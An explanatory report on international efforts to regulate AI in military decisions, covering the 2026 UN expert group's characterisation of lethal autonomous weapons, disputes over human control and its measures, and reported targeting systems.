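# International agreements on AI in military decisions and other severe AI risks

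## The proposal and the terms it uses

International agreements on military AI are commitments that governments make to one another about how their armed forces may build and use artificial intelligence. They range from joint statements of principle to treaties, though no global treaty on the subject exists yet. Since 2013, diplomats have debated weapons that choose their own targets. They began discussing software that advises military decision-makers only in 2023, according to *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Palayer and Bruun, 2025), published in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI).

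The World Economic Forum, the Geneva organisation best known for its yearly meeting in Davos, announced its 2024 risk report on 10 January 2024. The announcement, *Global Risks 2024* (2024), recommends that global cooperation focus on "rapidly building guardrails for the most disruptive emerging risks". The only example in that recommendation is "agreements addressing the integration of AI in conflict decision-making". A guardrail in this sense is a limit on how people build or use AI, meant to hold even when a user would gain by crossing it. Conflict decision-making includes decisions to fight, to strike a particular target and, in the most extreme case, to launch nuclear weapons.

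To explain the call, the full text of the World Economic Forum's *The Global Risks Report 2024* (2024) sorts responses to global risks by how much cooperation each one needs. A city can build flood defences on its own, and a vaccine from a few companies can help everybody. Military AI is at the other end of the scale, because one state's restraint does little good if its rival carries on. The report places it under what it calls mutual restraint, in which two or more parties that have a dangerous capability agree not to use it.

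The World Economic Forum is not a government, and its call binds nobody. The rankings in its reports are also weaker evidence about military AI than they look, because the AI category covers lost jobs, biased software and false information as well as weapons, and a high rank could reflect concern about any of these. In September and October 2023, the Forum asked 1,490 experts to rate 34 risks, and "adverse outcomes of AI technologies" ranked 29th over two years and 6th over ten. The *Global Risks Report 2026* (2026) ranked the equivalent item 30th over two years and 5th over ten, the largest rise of any risk between the two horizons. The item also entered the top ten for the current year, at 8th, though only 4% of respondents picked it.

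A more relevant question in the 2024 survey let respondents choose up to three remedies for each risk. For AI, 48% chose global treaties, behind public education (58%), national regulation (54%) and research (51%). For armed conflict between states, 78% chose global treaties. AI in military decisions belongs to both categories, and the case for international agreements on it comes mostly from its connection to armed conflict.

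### One decision, step by step

Military decisions roughly follow a sequence of sensor data, assessment, option, authorisation, action and review, though armies name these steps differently. In a hypothetical case, rockets have twice hit an army's fuel depot, and the commander wants to find the launcher.

The sensor data is drone video, satellite pictures and intercepted radio traffic, far more than a team of analysts can review. AI can do the first round of sorting. Project Maven, which the US Department of Defense started in 2017, uses image-recognition networks to pick out and classify possible targets, according to *Code, Command, and Conflict* (Mishra, Pandey and colleagues, 2025), a study-group paper from Harvard's Belfer Center.

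The next step is to assess what the pictures mean. Software may combine the feeds and label a vehicle under some trees as a rocket launcher, with 87% confidence. That figure depends on the examples in the training data, and a long farm lorry under a tarpaulin may resemble the rocket launchers among them.

The staff then draws up options: shell the spot now, send an armed drone in twenty minutes, or keep watching to learn where the crew reloads. Planning software can draft and rank these options. The US military already had an AI tool for planning transport and supplies in the 1990s.

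The commander authorises the action, perhaps with a military lawyer at hand. AI can affect this step without performing it. The commander sees a ranked list with a number beside each entry, and the next rockets may be minutes away, so it is easy to take the top entry. The tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking is usually called automation bias.

If the action is a shell fired at coordinates that the commander approved, a person chose the target. The commander could instead release a loitering munition, a small armed drone that circles over an area, set to hit any launcher it detects. This is an autonomous weapon, meaning that once activated, it selects and attacks targets without further human action. UN texts use the term "lethal autonomous weapons systems". In this case the commander authorises a search, and the weapon assesses the particular vehicle after the authorisation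 instead of before it.

In the review, analysts compare pictures from before and after the strike and record the result. AI can help with this too. If the software wrongly classified a vehicle as a launcher and analysts record "launcher destroyed" on that basis alone, engineers may later train the next version on the mistake.

Apart from the loitering munition, the AI systems in this story are decision-support systems, software that analyses data and offers assessments, targets or courses of action to a human who decides. Requiring a person to authorise each strike on an identified target would prohibit the munition but change nothing else in the story, including the label on the lorry.

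Larger decisions follow the same steps. Nuclear command and control consists of the warning sensors, communications and procedures a state uses to decide on and order the use of nuclear weapons. Here the sensor may be an early-warning satellite, and the person authorising may be a head of state with minutes to decide.

### What the law of war already requires

Military AI does not start from a legal blank. International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, places three duties on anyone who plans or carries out an attack:

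- Distinction: attackers must tell fighters and military objects from civilians and civilian objects, and aim only at the former. The launcher is a lawful target; the farm lorry is not.
- Proportionality: attackers must hold back if they expect civilian harm that would be excessive compared with the military advantage. If the launcher's crew parks beside a full clinic, the commander may have to wait.
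- Precaution: attackers must take feasible steps to check the target and reduce the harm. The commander sends the drone round for a second look, or picks a smaller warhead.

According to SIPRI, states in the UN's main forum on autonomous weapons have agreed that international humanitarian law applies to these weapons and that humans must remain responsible for decisions to use them. They have not agreed on what this means for how the weapons are designed.

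Denise Garcia, a political scientist at Northeastern University, argues in the Global Challenges Foundation's *Artificial Intelligence* overview that the three duties require an understanding of context and an ethical judgement that current AI systems lack. This seems right for proportionality. No sensor measures whether harm is "excessive", and two experienced commanders may honestly disagree about the clinic. It is less clear for distinction, since image recognition was built for tasks like telling one kind of vehicle from another. AI may even help with precaution. Mishra and colleagues describe warning systems that look for civilians passing through, or for the symbols on humanitarian sites, and pause an attack when they detect them. The argument from humanitarian law is therefore stronger for some steps of the decision than for others, and an agreement that treated "AI in targeting" as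 one thing would not reflect this.

The law is also limited because these three duties govern only how armies fight once they are fighting. They do not settle what a government should do when a warning system wrongly reports an attack, or when software classes a rival's aircraft near the border as a threat. In 2024 the Forum was worried largely about cases like these, which come under escalation, meaning a step that makes a conflict wider or more violent, whether or not anyone intended it. Guardrails against escalation therefore need a basis other than the three duties.

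### From statement to treaty

Governments can commit themselves in several forms. In rough order of legal strength:

| Form | What it obliges a state to do | How a state gets out of it |
|---|---|---|
| Unilateral statement | Follow the policy it has announced, for the sake of its reputation | Announces a different policy |
| Confidence-building measure | Carry out a voluntary step, such as answering a hotline or giving notice of an exercise; its forces stay as they are | Stops doing it |
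| Political declaration | Act on principles it has endorsed in public alongside others; no legal duty | Drops or ignores its endorsement |
| UN General Assembly resolution | Consider a recommendation; the Assembly can also instruct UN officials to hold talks or write reports | Votes against it or disregards it |
| Binding treaty | Obey the terms as law once it has ratified them | Withdraws formally, usually after a period of notice |

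The US Department of Defense made a commitment of the first kind in 2020, when it adopted five ethical principles for its own AI. A presidential order reinforced them in 2023, and the next president revoked that order in 2025. The weakness of such commitments is that a government can revoke them without any other country's consent, but for the same reason it can make them quickly.

Most of the recent activity has been in political declarations. More than 50 states have endorsed the US-sponsored Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy. At a summit in Seoul in September 2024, 63 countries adopted a "Blueprint for Action" on military AI, as Palayer and Bruun report, while China, India and Israel attended but did not adopt it. Garcia objects that a state faces no penalty for ignoring such documents, though she grants that they can help build consensus.

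General Assembly resolutions affect diplomatic schedules more than they affect armies. The December 2024 resolution on autonomous weapons, for example, asked the Secretary-General to arrange two days of consultations in New York, open to every UN member. A treaty is the only form of agreement that creates law. The most likely existing framework for one is the Conventional Weapons Convention of 1980, whose 128 parties decide by consensus and could add a protocol on autonomous weapons. A Group of Governmental Experts (the "expert group") drafts text for the parties.

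A legally weaker agreement can have more practical effect than a stronger one, because a treaty binds only the states that join it. Garcia, in *AI in military decision-making*, points out that moving the talks to the General Assembly would let in more countries and end the need for consensus, but that the major military powers might then not take part. A hotline that two nuclear rivals answer is one of the weaker forms in the table, yet in a crisis it could matter more than a treaty neither has signed.

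### The case for agreement, and the case for military AI

Garcia wrote that chapter for the Global Challenges Foundation's 2026 report on catastrophic risks, and it summarizes the argument for agreement. Military AI systems are hard to predict and interpret. They may do well in testing but fail in the field, where conditions differ from the training data and an enemy is trying to fool them. They also shorten the time for decisions, so leaders in a crisis between nuclear powers may feel pushed to approve a response before they understand what is happening. Responsibility becomes less clear when a commander has followed a recommendation that nobody can explain.

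Garcia's case for an international agreement, rather than just better engineering at home, rests on competition between states. She argues that states that fear falling behind put systems into service before testing them enough. They also keep their capabilities secret, so rivals assume the worst and hurry in turn. A single government can test its own software more carefully, but it cannot slow that race alone. Garcia adds that the chance to act is shrinking, because armed forces are building their institutions around these tools and will find them hard to remove.

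Supporters of military AI point to speed, accuracy and fewer civilian deaths. An army that finds an enemy launcher in four minutes instead of forty may save the people the launcher would have hit. Mishra and colleagues expect deep learning to improve targeting and reduce mistaken identifications, so that fewer civilians are harmed by accident. Garcia also lists faster responses and fewer casualties among the benefits, but she calls machine-learning systems "inherently unreliable". That claim is harder to defend, because the fair comparison is with tired analysts watching too many screens.

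The reduction in deaths has not yet been demonstrated, and Mishra and colleagues qualify the claim with "potentially". Even if each strike is more accurate, total harm might rise, because finding targets now takes little effort and militaries could carry out many more strikes.

The two sides disagree most about speed. Speed gives an army a clear advantage over a slower enemy, but once both armies have it, neither is ahead and both have less time to think. This is a typical arms-control problem, in which each side would be better off if both held back but worse off if it held back alone. The supporters' best reply is that a state that keeps its word while its rival cheats gives up the advantage for nothing. The strength of that reply depends on whether anyone could detect the cheating.

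### Five questions for any agreement

Suppose two rivals try to write down the simplest possible guardrail, that a person must approve every strike. Before they can sign it they have to settle at least these points:

1. Which decisions does it cover? It might reach only the final approval, or also the software that put the lorry on the list, or the warning system that reported an attack in the first place.
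2. What standard must the person meet? A commander who clicks "approve" after ten seconds has approved something. Whether that amounts to human control, meaning the ability to understand, decide, limit and stop what a system does, is another matter.
3. What legal form should it take? A joint statement could be ready in weeks and gone after an election. A treaty takes longer and might lose the states that matter most.
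4. What checks would show that the other side complies? An inspector can count missiles. A drone that waits for approval may look exactly like one that does not, and a software update can turn the first into the second.
5. How soon must it be in place? In July 2024 UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged states to adopt a binding instrument on autonomous weapons by the end of 2026, and that request left out most decision-support software.

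## Which military decisions an agreement would cover

Guterres's request covered only decisions to attack. AI can also affect a state's decisions about going to war, choosing targets, launching cyber operations and using nuclear weapons. States discuss these decisions in separate forums, and barely discuss some of them at all.

| Decision | What AI does or could do | Where states discuss it at the UN |
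|---|---|---|
| Going to war | Forecast a rival's moves for a cabinet; respond automatically to an apparent attack | General Assembly debates on military AI as a whole |
| Choosing a target | Sort sensor data and propose people, vehicles or buildings to strike | General Assembly debates on military AI as a whole |
| Attacking the target | Find a target and fire without further approval | The expert group under the Conventional Weapons Convention |
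| Launching a cyber operation | Detect an intrusion and strike back within seconds | The Global Mechanism on state conduct in cyberspace |
| Using nuclear weapons | Interpret warning data and shape the options that leaders see | General Assembly debates; the Conventional Weapons Convention does not apply |

Research on AI and the decision to go to war is fairly new. *Computer says, “war”* (Erskine and Miller, 2026) introduces a collection of articles on the subject and describes two ways AI could enter the decision. One is automated self-defence, where a machine's response starts the war. Uncrewed submarines from two rival navies might meet and react to each other, or software might respond to a cyber attack before any minister knows about it. The other is decision support, where a model predicts what the enemy will do and the cabinet considers the prediction when deciding.

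Erskine and Miller cite reports that a security consultancy and contractors working with US special forces have tested models for predicting attacks. They call a more direct role for AI "imminent and inevitable", a forecast based on how useful the tools look and on governments' fear of falling behind. Indirect use is easier to establish, because intelligence agencies already use AI to collect and analyse material that reaches ministers.

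Their main worry is that leaders will mistake fluent output for considered judgement and defer to it. They argue partly that language models cannot reason or understand, which many AI researchers dispute. But the worry would be reasonable even if models could do both, because a cabinet can rely too heavily even on a forecaster that is right nine times in ten.

The UN Charter governs the start of a war and prohibits the use of force, with a few exceptions such as self-defence. UN General Assembly resolution 80/57 mentions a lower threshold for conflict, but as a possible effect of autonomous weapons. It does not address governments using AI forecasts to decide whether to go to war.

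Cyber operations have their own UN forum. A working group on digital security ended in 2025 by creating a permanent body, the Global Mechanism, to deal with state behaviour in cyberspace generally. It was due to start by March 2026 (CADE, *OEWG 2021-2025 adopts its Final Report*). The digital-rights group Global Partners Digital (2025) found that even the few references to humanitarian law in the founding report were removed over successive drafts. If states could not agree to restate that humanitarian law applies, they are probably some way from agreeing which cyber operations a person must approve.

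### The expert group's description of an autonomous weapon

The decision to attack is the only military decision that a detailed text covers. The expert group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, as its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, told a United Nations meeting the following week. The report includes an agreed "characterisation" of lethal autonomous weapons systems. Diplomats prefer that word to "definition" because it leaves a later treaty free to define these weapons differently.

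When the group's last session opened on 31 August, the characterisation was paragraph 25 of the draft. Delegates read out much of the wording as they argued over it, and an automatic transcript from the United Nations (2026) records the debate. The draft had four parts:

- The opening sentence described one or more weapons joined to "functionally integrated" technology, so that the whole can "identify, select and engage a target" with no human operator stepping in.
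- Subparagraph (a) had two sentences. Under the first, a system still counts if a human has programmed in a set of potential targets or their characteristics. Under the second, it does not count if the people planning, deciding on or carrying out the attack determine the "specific target or specific group of targets".
- Under subparagraph (b), a system still counts if it injures people or damages objects without killing anyone.
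- Subparagraph (c) let states revise the description later, or include or exclude particular types of weapon.

Hours before the adoption, in den Bosch put on record how the group understood the paragraph, then numbered 25. By that point, the paragraph classified a system by what it "is capable of" doing. According to the United Nations transcript, he said that neither the purpose for which engineers designed the system nor its primary function matters. The group had considered wording about purpose and function but had not adopted it. He added that a "specific group of targets" means one that the attackers have determined themselves, such as a particular enemy formation. If the attackers name only a category and the system works out which objects in it to strike, the paragraph covers that system.

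In the fuel depot case, the description covers a munition that the commander sends to hunt for any launcher in the valley, but not the same munition sent to hit the launcher under those trees, because the commander has then determined the specific target.

Falling within the paragraph's scope has no legal consequence yet. As Pakistan's delegate told the session, the paragraph defines what the work covers and does not prohibit or permit anything by itself.

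### What each word lets in or leaves out

Many definitions of autonomous weapons use only two verbs. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), for example, describes them as systems that "select and engage" targets. Sari (2026), in a legal paper on target selection, quotes a similar definition and notes that the chair's text added "identify".

The word "identify" matters because the rules would cover only a system that identifies, selects and engages targets. If analysts marked every vehicle in a district as hostile or harmless and loaded the results into a drone, which then picked a hostile one and fired, a state could argue that the drone lies outside the rules because humans did the identifying. *Make It or Break It* (Varella, 2025) reports that delegations were already arguing over the wording for these functions in September 2025. The CCW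 Group of Governmental Experts' *Rolling Text* (December 2025) contained "identify" along with a new clause under which a system still counts if an operator sets the target's parameters. *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* (Acheson, 2026) reports that the chair added the clause to answer fears of a narrower scope, but that some observers still thought it inadequate.

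South Africa wanted to go further and write "positively identify", to require more certainty before a weapon fires. But the phrase would have helped define which weapons the rules cover, so it could have excluded the least reliable ones. A crude weapon that fires at anything warm, for example, does not positively identify anything. A requirement for accuracy belongs among the obligations, so that using a weapon that fails it would break the rules.

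The dispute over "select and engage" was about who selects the targets when a human names a group. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of war, feared that states would read "group of targets" as a whole class, such as tanks in general, so that a weapon that chose which tanks to attack would not be covered. Pakistan similarly argued that, because commanders define groups by their characteristics, the exclusion in the text's second sentence could cancel the inclusion in the first. China had the opposite concern and asked for the first sentence to be deleted because it might cover ordinary missiles.

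In den Bosch's explanation matches the position of Pakistan and the ICRC in substance. But it is weaker than treaty wording, and a government that dislikes it could later argue for a different reading. In den Bosch also did not mention time when he recorded the group's understandings. Brazil had pointed out that a loitering munition might search for its assigned target for hours or days while the situation on the ground changes. Brazil wanted the exclusion to apply only if the attackers also determine "the time and circumstances of the engagement", and Switzerland supported this.

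States split along different lines over the word "lethal". The United States and India wanted the opening sentence to say "with lethal force". Russia proposed "causing death to a person", and China wanted to limit the description to systems designed to kill people. Russia's wording would exclude a drone that hunts radar stations and destroys an unstaffed one. China's would let a manufacturer argue that the drone isn't covered because it was designed to destroy equipment, even if it could just as easily attack the crew.

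Before they spoke, France told the session that humanitarian law has no definition of lethality. Switzerland, which spoke after them, warned that the new phrases would create new arguments over interpretation. The capability test answers China's version fairly clearly, because a weapon that can do what the paragraph describes is covered, whatever its maker says it is for.

### Software that proposes targets

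Russia also wanted the description to cover systems whose parts are in different places, with the launcher in one unit and the target-selection software in another. The United States suggested a phrase about "integrated functions", which would have much the same effect. Targeting software connected directly to a launcher can therefore count with it as one autonomous weapon, unless the army puts a person between them to approve each target. France's ambassador confirmed that only existing law applies where a human does the targeting.

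An officer who reviews targets proposed by software may add very little to the decision. Suppose software goes through the phone records of 10,000 people and proposes 200 of them as fighters, and an officer rejects six. The officer has authorised 194 strikes and is legally responsible for them, but the software ruled out 9,800 people and put forward every name the officer saw. The expert group's text covers an autonomous weapon hunting for one launcher in an empty valley but not this software, even though the software makes a much larger choice.

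The public has only partial information about how far armies already work this way. Much of the official record concerns access to the tools. Erskine and Miller list several company announcements from late 2024: Anthropic made its Claude models available to US defence and intelligence agencies through the data firm Palantir, Meta opened its Llama models to US national security agencies, and OpenAI joined the arms maker Anduril to work on air defence. Palantir said the Claude arrangement would help officials "in their decision-making processes". None of these announcements shows that a model helped pick a particular target.

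In November 2023, during the war in Gaza, the Israeli military described on its website a system called Habsora, or "the Gospel", that used AI to produce targets quickly. In April 2024, the journalist Yuval Abraham reported more serious claims in *+972 Magazine* about a second system, Lavender. Unnamed Israeli intelligence officers told him that it had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, and that officers sometimes spent about 20 seconds on a target before approving it. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants and described the system as a database for cross-checking intelligence. Both sides accept that software helps analysts find targets, but the 37,000 figure and the 20-second approvals rest on anonymous testimony.

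Ukrainian officials have openly promoted drones whose software steers the last stretch towards a target the pilot has picked, because jamming often cuts the radio link there. Those drones would fall outside the expert group's description. It is harder to establish whether others fall within it. Ukraine's delegate asked the expert group to consider "realistic scenarios" for using autonomous weapons, without saying that Ukraine uses them. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots told the same session that reports of battlefield testing and use were rising, including of systems that could detect and kill people autonomously. It also mentioned reports of civilian casualties. The coalition was summarising other people's reports and named no particular attack.

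The evidence on the 2026 war with Iran is provisional. Press coverage in March listed Iran and the Gulf among the places where armed forces had used AI-assisted, semi-autonomous weapons. Such reports can show that software played some part in an attack, but applying the expert group's test also requires knowing who determined each specific target. News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) notes that public information does not always show how far humans were involved in a given attack.

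### Four hard cases

Many warships carry guns that can shoot down incoming missiles automatically, because a crew has only seconds to react. The crew switches the system on and sets the speeds and directions that count as a threat. Under the expert group's text, the system appears to be an autonomous weapon, because humans set the characteristics of potential targets and the system selects the actual one. Subparagraph (b) includes it even though it destroys an object. Few people want to ban these guns. China argued that long-existing weapons should not be part of the discussion, and subparagraph (c) would let states exempt the guns later. States could also keep the guns in scope and write rules that the guns already meet, such as a limit on where and when the crew may switch them on.

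A loitering munition that loses its radio link is harder to classify, because the answer depends on what happened before the link failed. If the operator had already assigned it one particular vehicle, it stays outside the description, even though nobody can call it off if a school bus pulls up alongside. If the operator had sent it to look for vehicles and planned to approve each strike by radio, the answer depends on how it is programmed to respond when the link fails. If it would carry on and choose a target itself, the capability test should bring it within the description even if the link never fails. If it would fly home or crash harmlessly, it stays outside because it cannot attack on its own. Turkey told the group that weapons must keep some autonomy to complete their missions under jamming, so a rule on fallback modes would meet resistance.

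On the ordinary reading, a target list that an officer approves in seconds is not covered, since a person has approved every specific target. However, In den Bosch said that the attackers must have determined a group of targets "themselves", and an officer who accepts 200 names in one click has arguably determined nothing. If the list then goes straight to armed drones, a state could claim that the whole arrangement is an autonomous weapon. That claim is weak, and it would fail if the officer opened each file, even briefly. Paragraph 25 sets no standard for how much checking should count as human control.

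In the fourth case, a cabinet reads an AI forecast of an 80% chance of enemy attack within 48 hours and decides to strike first. No part of the expert group's text applies, because the forecast is not a weapon, ministers made the decision, and pilots may carry it out with ordinary bombs on targets that human analysts chose. The UN Charter applies, but it does not specify what evidence a government may rely on or whether anyone must check how the forecast was produced. Of the four cases, this one could do the most harm, and existing drafts come least close to covering it.

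### A wide scope or a narrow one

SIPRI (2025) interviewed diplomats from every UN regional group and found that, after more than ten years of talks, states still disagreed on what an autonomous weapon is. They disagree partly because each side expects the definition to decide the outcome. A narrow definition, limited to machines built to kill people with no human input, would cover few weapons that any army admits to having. Russia and China would find it easier to accept, but it would be much less valuable to Pakistan, Brazil and the ICRC, which are concerned about weapons that receive a broad target profile and then select their own targets.

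A wide definition covers those weapons and also the ship's guns. States that have or want such systems worry about this definition. India also raised the problem that the components are dual-use, with both civilian and military uses. A camera chip and an image classifier might end up in a drone or a tractor, and India wanted an assurance that the text would not hold back civilian research.

The most promising approach is for an agreement to cover a wide range of systems but ban only some of them. The draft elements do this by prohibiting some systems and regulating others. The ICRC (2026) proposes banning autonomous weapons that target people directly and allowing the rest to target only objects that are military by nature. The permitted weapons could target a tank, but not a civilian lorry that soldiers have borrowed. Under rules like these, a navy could keep its missile defences even though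 the agreement covers them.

The consensus of September 2026 is only weak evidence that states would accept this arrangement, because the text created no obligations. Russia welcomed the report but said in the same speech that it saw no convincing case for new restrictions. Austria complained that a few delegations had forced late changes and that important paragraphs had disappeared. In November the convention's Review Conference gave the group two more years to develop an instrument, without deciding whether it would be binding, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). States will probably argue over scope again when they negotiate obligations.

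Adding decision-support software to the same instrument would extend it to the reported practices in Gaza, which the present text does not cover. The instrument would then also apply to intelligence agencies, which rarely disclose their methods, and to almost every modern army, including those of governments that favour a treaty on autonomous weapons. Ukraine's delegate told the group that how well any instrument works depends on whether states are ready to accept it. That is true, but the same argument could justify leaving out every system that a major power already uses.

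A separate, lighter commitment on targeting software seems more realistic. It could cover any software that proposes specific people or objects for attack, whatever technology it uses, and exclude software for maps, logistics and translation. Forecasts for cabinets would need different terms, which would have to bind ministers and their advisers. A government might agree to have analysts test an AI warning against independent evidence before it acts, but it is unlikely to let a rival see how they do so.

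## What human control would have to mean

A rule that a person must approve a strike needs a standard for what that person must do. Almost every government in the debate supports human control in general, including some that oppose new rules. At a UN meeting in September 2026, Russia called human control important for complying with humanitarian law but wanted each state to choose the "specific forms and methods", according to a transcript from the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. A state could then call almost any arrangement human control.

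Engineers and officers often describe a person's role by its place in the "loop" of finding and attacking a target. Suppose the commander in the fuel depot case sends a munition to hunt for any launcher in the valley. The usual terms would mean:

- Human in the loop: the munition finds a launcher, then waits until an operator approves the attack.
- Human on the loop: the munition attacks by itself, but an operator watches and can stop it.
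- Human out of the loop: the munition attacks by itself, and nobody can intervene after launch.

These terms describe a person's position in the decision but not what the person knows. An operator in the loop who has five seconds to judge a blurred picture may have less control over the outcome than a commander out of the loop who sends a munition out for ten minutes over a stretch of desert that scouts have just searched. Diplomats have therefore looked for phrases that describe the quality of control.

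### The competing formulas

Campaigners prefer "meaningful human control". Article 36 (2016), a British organisation named after a treaty article on reviewing new weapons, proposed four elements for it:

- predictable, reliable and transparent technology
- accurate information for the user about the intended outcome, the technology and the context
- timely human judgement, with the potential to intervene in time
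- accountability to a certain standard

Article 36 feared that states would broaden the legal meaning of "an attack". If an army can treat a week of strikes across a province as one attack, one human judgement at the start might cover all of them.

Human control still needs to be defined. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019), in a paper for a committee of robotics and arms-control researchers, describe the phrase as a placeholder. They argue that control must make accountability possible and leave decisions about people's lives to a moral agent. This would require suitable training and design in armies, and states would have to agree on which decisions only humans may make. The ICRC still uses the phrase, most recently in the title of its *Autonomous weapons* (2026), a statement from the November Review Conference.

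The CCW Group of Governmental Experts worked for a long time with the term "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which appears in its December 2025 text. Under "context-appropriate" control, a navy could supervise a weapon less closely over open sea than an army does over a town. Human Rights Watch (2025) welcomed the term as a related concept but continued to ask for the word "meaningful". Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* records that the chair asked states in 2025 whether the term allowed indirect control, exercised before the system selects a target.

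US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023, requires autonomous weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve each target, but many autonomous weapons must pass a senior review before development and again before fielding.

The practical differences are easier to see in the depot case, though governments could dispute any of these readings:

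| Formula | Main users | When the commander could send the munition to hunt for launchers |
|---|---|---|
| Meaningful human control | Campaigners, the ICRC | If the commander understands how it behaves and has current information about the valley, and someone could intervene in time |
| Context-appropriate human judgement and control | The expert group's text of December 2025 | If supervision matches the setting, so less of it for a short search of empty ground |
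| Control and human judgement | The expert group's final session | If people make the legal judgement; limits built into the weapon can count towards control |
| Appropriate levels of human judgment | The US Department of Defense | If the weapon has passed its tests and reviews and the commander has used proper care |

The third formula dates from the expert group's last session, where the chair reversed the older phrase. The transcript, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), shows how much the order mattered to delegates. Israel supported the change because "human judgement and control", as a single concept, could suggest that a person must supervise the weapon throughout. The United Kingdom argued that human mechanisms are only one part of the controls an army needs. Pakistan objected that if only the judgement is "human", a reader might conclude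 that a machine can control itself, although people set the search area, the time limit and the target profile. Norway called the reversal "already a major concession" and would accept it only if the surrounding paragraphs kept the substance. Human Rights Watch (2026) wanted "human" attached to both nouns.

The adopted report kept the new order. Campaigners had noticed the trend, and a side event listed by the UN's disarmament office, UNODA (2026), had "the Retreat from 'Meaningful'" in its title.

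China's language is harder to interpret. It stresses human oversight of military AI, but *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics*, from the Lieber Institute at West Point, the US military academy, warns against reading this as leadership on restraint. China supports a binding instrument only "when conditions are ripe", which in practice means after states have agreed on definitions and scope.

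### The measures behind the phrase

The expert group's operational measures matter more than the choice of formula because a commander can act on them. They were in paragraph 36 of the July 2026 draft, and their numbers changed several times during the final session.

Under the first measure in the December 2025 version, states would operate autonomous weapons under a responsible chain of command, with a human assessing the legal obligations and giving due regard to ethical considerations. Israel found the combination confusing and wanted to keep only part of it. The adopted text does not mention ethics, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026). A commander would still have to assess whether an attack is lawful, but the measure would no longer prompt them to consider whether a lawful attack is right.

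The next requirements are limits on the types of target, the duration and the geographical area. These would work well for the depot commander, who could confine the munition to rocket launchers in one valley for twenty minutes. But the drafts set no figures, as the ICRC's delegate pointed out. A state could therefore meet the requirements while allowing a search of 500 square kilometres for two days.

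States also disagreed about limiting the number of attacks. The December text let commanders limit how many engagements a weapon could carry out on its own. The chair later removed this provision because "scale of operation" was thought to cover it already. Norway, Nigeria and several others asked for it to be restored, and Norway said a commander could require fresh authorisation after a set number of attacks. The provision seems worth having, because time and area limits do little to restrain forty munitions released together over a small valley, whereas a limit of three strikes would force someone to look at the results.

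Limits of this kind reduce the damage from a malfunction but don't improve the weapon's behaviour. iPRAW, an international panel of researchers on autonomous weapons, called the approach "boxed autonomy" and stressed that predictability is a technical feature of the system. If the munition mistakes farm lorries for launchers, it will still do so within the permitted area, though less often if there are fewer lorries there.

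A third measure would bar the weapon from materially changing its mission parameters unless a human made or authorised the change. The December version specifically mentioned changes made through real-time machine learning. Israel preferred to forbid only changes that would violate humanitarian law. Turkey accepted the measure on the understanding that a weapon may still navigate and protect itself within parameters a human had authorised. A munition that flies round a storm would comply on either view, but one that finds the valley empty and starts searching the next valley should not count as complying unless the commander had authorised that too.

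The last measure is a way to stop the weapon, described in the December text as timely deactivation "and/or" a mechanism for self-destruction or self-neutralisation. The "and/or" means that if an enemy jams the radio link, a munition that nobody can recall could still satisfy the measure by destroying itself when its time runs out. That protects people who arrive the next day, but not anyone who comes near the target during the attack.

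The group also argued over four technical qualities in paragraph 39(c) of the July draft. Predictability means that users can tell in advance what the system will do, and reliability means that it keeps doing it. Explainability means that someone can give the reasons for a particular output, and traceability means that investigators can reconstruct afterwards how the system reached it. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) treated these requirements as part of implementing the ban on indiscriminate attacks. Some delegations replied that the terms have no agreed meaning in humanitarian law. The United Nations transcript of 3 September shows that the chair tried to keep them by adding explanations, but Human Rights Watch found that the final version had dropped all four.

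The chair told the later UN meeting that the final report still requires that people can understand a weapon's use and anticipated effects in different circumstances. Stop Killer Robots had argued in March that such understanding depends on predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability anyway. This is convincing for predictability and reliability, since nobody can anticipate the effects of a weapon that behaves erratically. It is less convincing for traceability, because a commander could foresee a strike's effects quite well using software that keeps no record of why it chose the target. An investigator would then have little evidence of why the target was chosen, so removing traceability was probably the more serious loss.

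### Whether the words change the law

States also disagreed on whether they had to carry out the control measures. The ICRC called the measures a minimum baseline and said all of them were required, although the details would vary from case to case. Canada denied that they were cumulative obligations. Israel wanted to introduce the list with "can include, where appropriate". It saw the measures as practical tools and said South Korea and the United States shared that view. Norway called the chair's introductory wording clever because it made the measures neither mandatory nor optional. The wording helped the group reach consensus but left the disagreement for later negotiators.

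Hours before the adoption, Turkey said for the record that the references to control and human judgement "do not establish new legal standards" and do not require constant direct control, according to the United Nations transcript. The ICRC's delegate had similarly told the group that humanitarian law does not necessarily require direct control over the weapon itself, and that the ICRC was describing existing rules.

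The disagreement is about what the existing rules require. The ICRC reads them as already requiring users to be able to anticipate, direct and limit the effects of their weapons in a specific attack. Turkey has not joined Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty that sets out detailed duties of precaution, and it accepts each "must" in the report only as far as its own obligations go. The ICRC and Turkey can therefore both endorse the sentence "this creates no new standard" and still expect different conduct from a commander.

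Pakistan's delegate distinguished taking care before a strike from having the capacity to intervene after launch. Suppose a commander studies the map, the weather and the test results, concludes in good faith that a strike will be lawful, and launches a munition that nobody can then restrain. The commander has been careful, but if a school bus then enters the valley, nobody can respond. Pakistan worried that the draft would let the commander's initial conclusion replace control. Norway raised a related point from Additional Protocol I, whose duty of constant care requires attackers to reassess as circumstances change. Israel objected to requiring a human determination for each specific use.

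The ICRC has the better argument where a state accepts those duties of precaution, because it is hard to take precautions against effects that nobody can limit. But the adopted wording does not require a reluctant state to agree. A Lieber Institute commentary concludes that the final report does little more than repeat existing humanitarian law.

### How well people check a machine

All the formulas assume that a person who looks at a machine's output will notice when it is wrong. Automation bias can undermine that assumption, and the December text included a request that states mitigate it "as much as possible". Experiments suggest that this is difficult.

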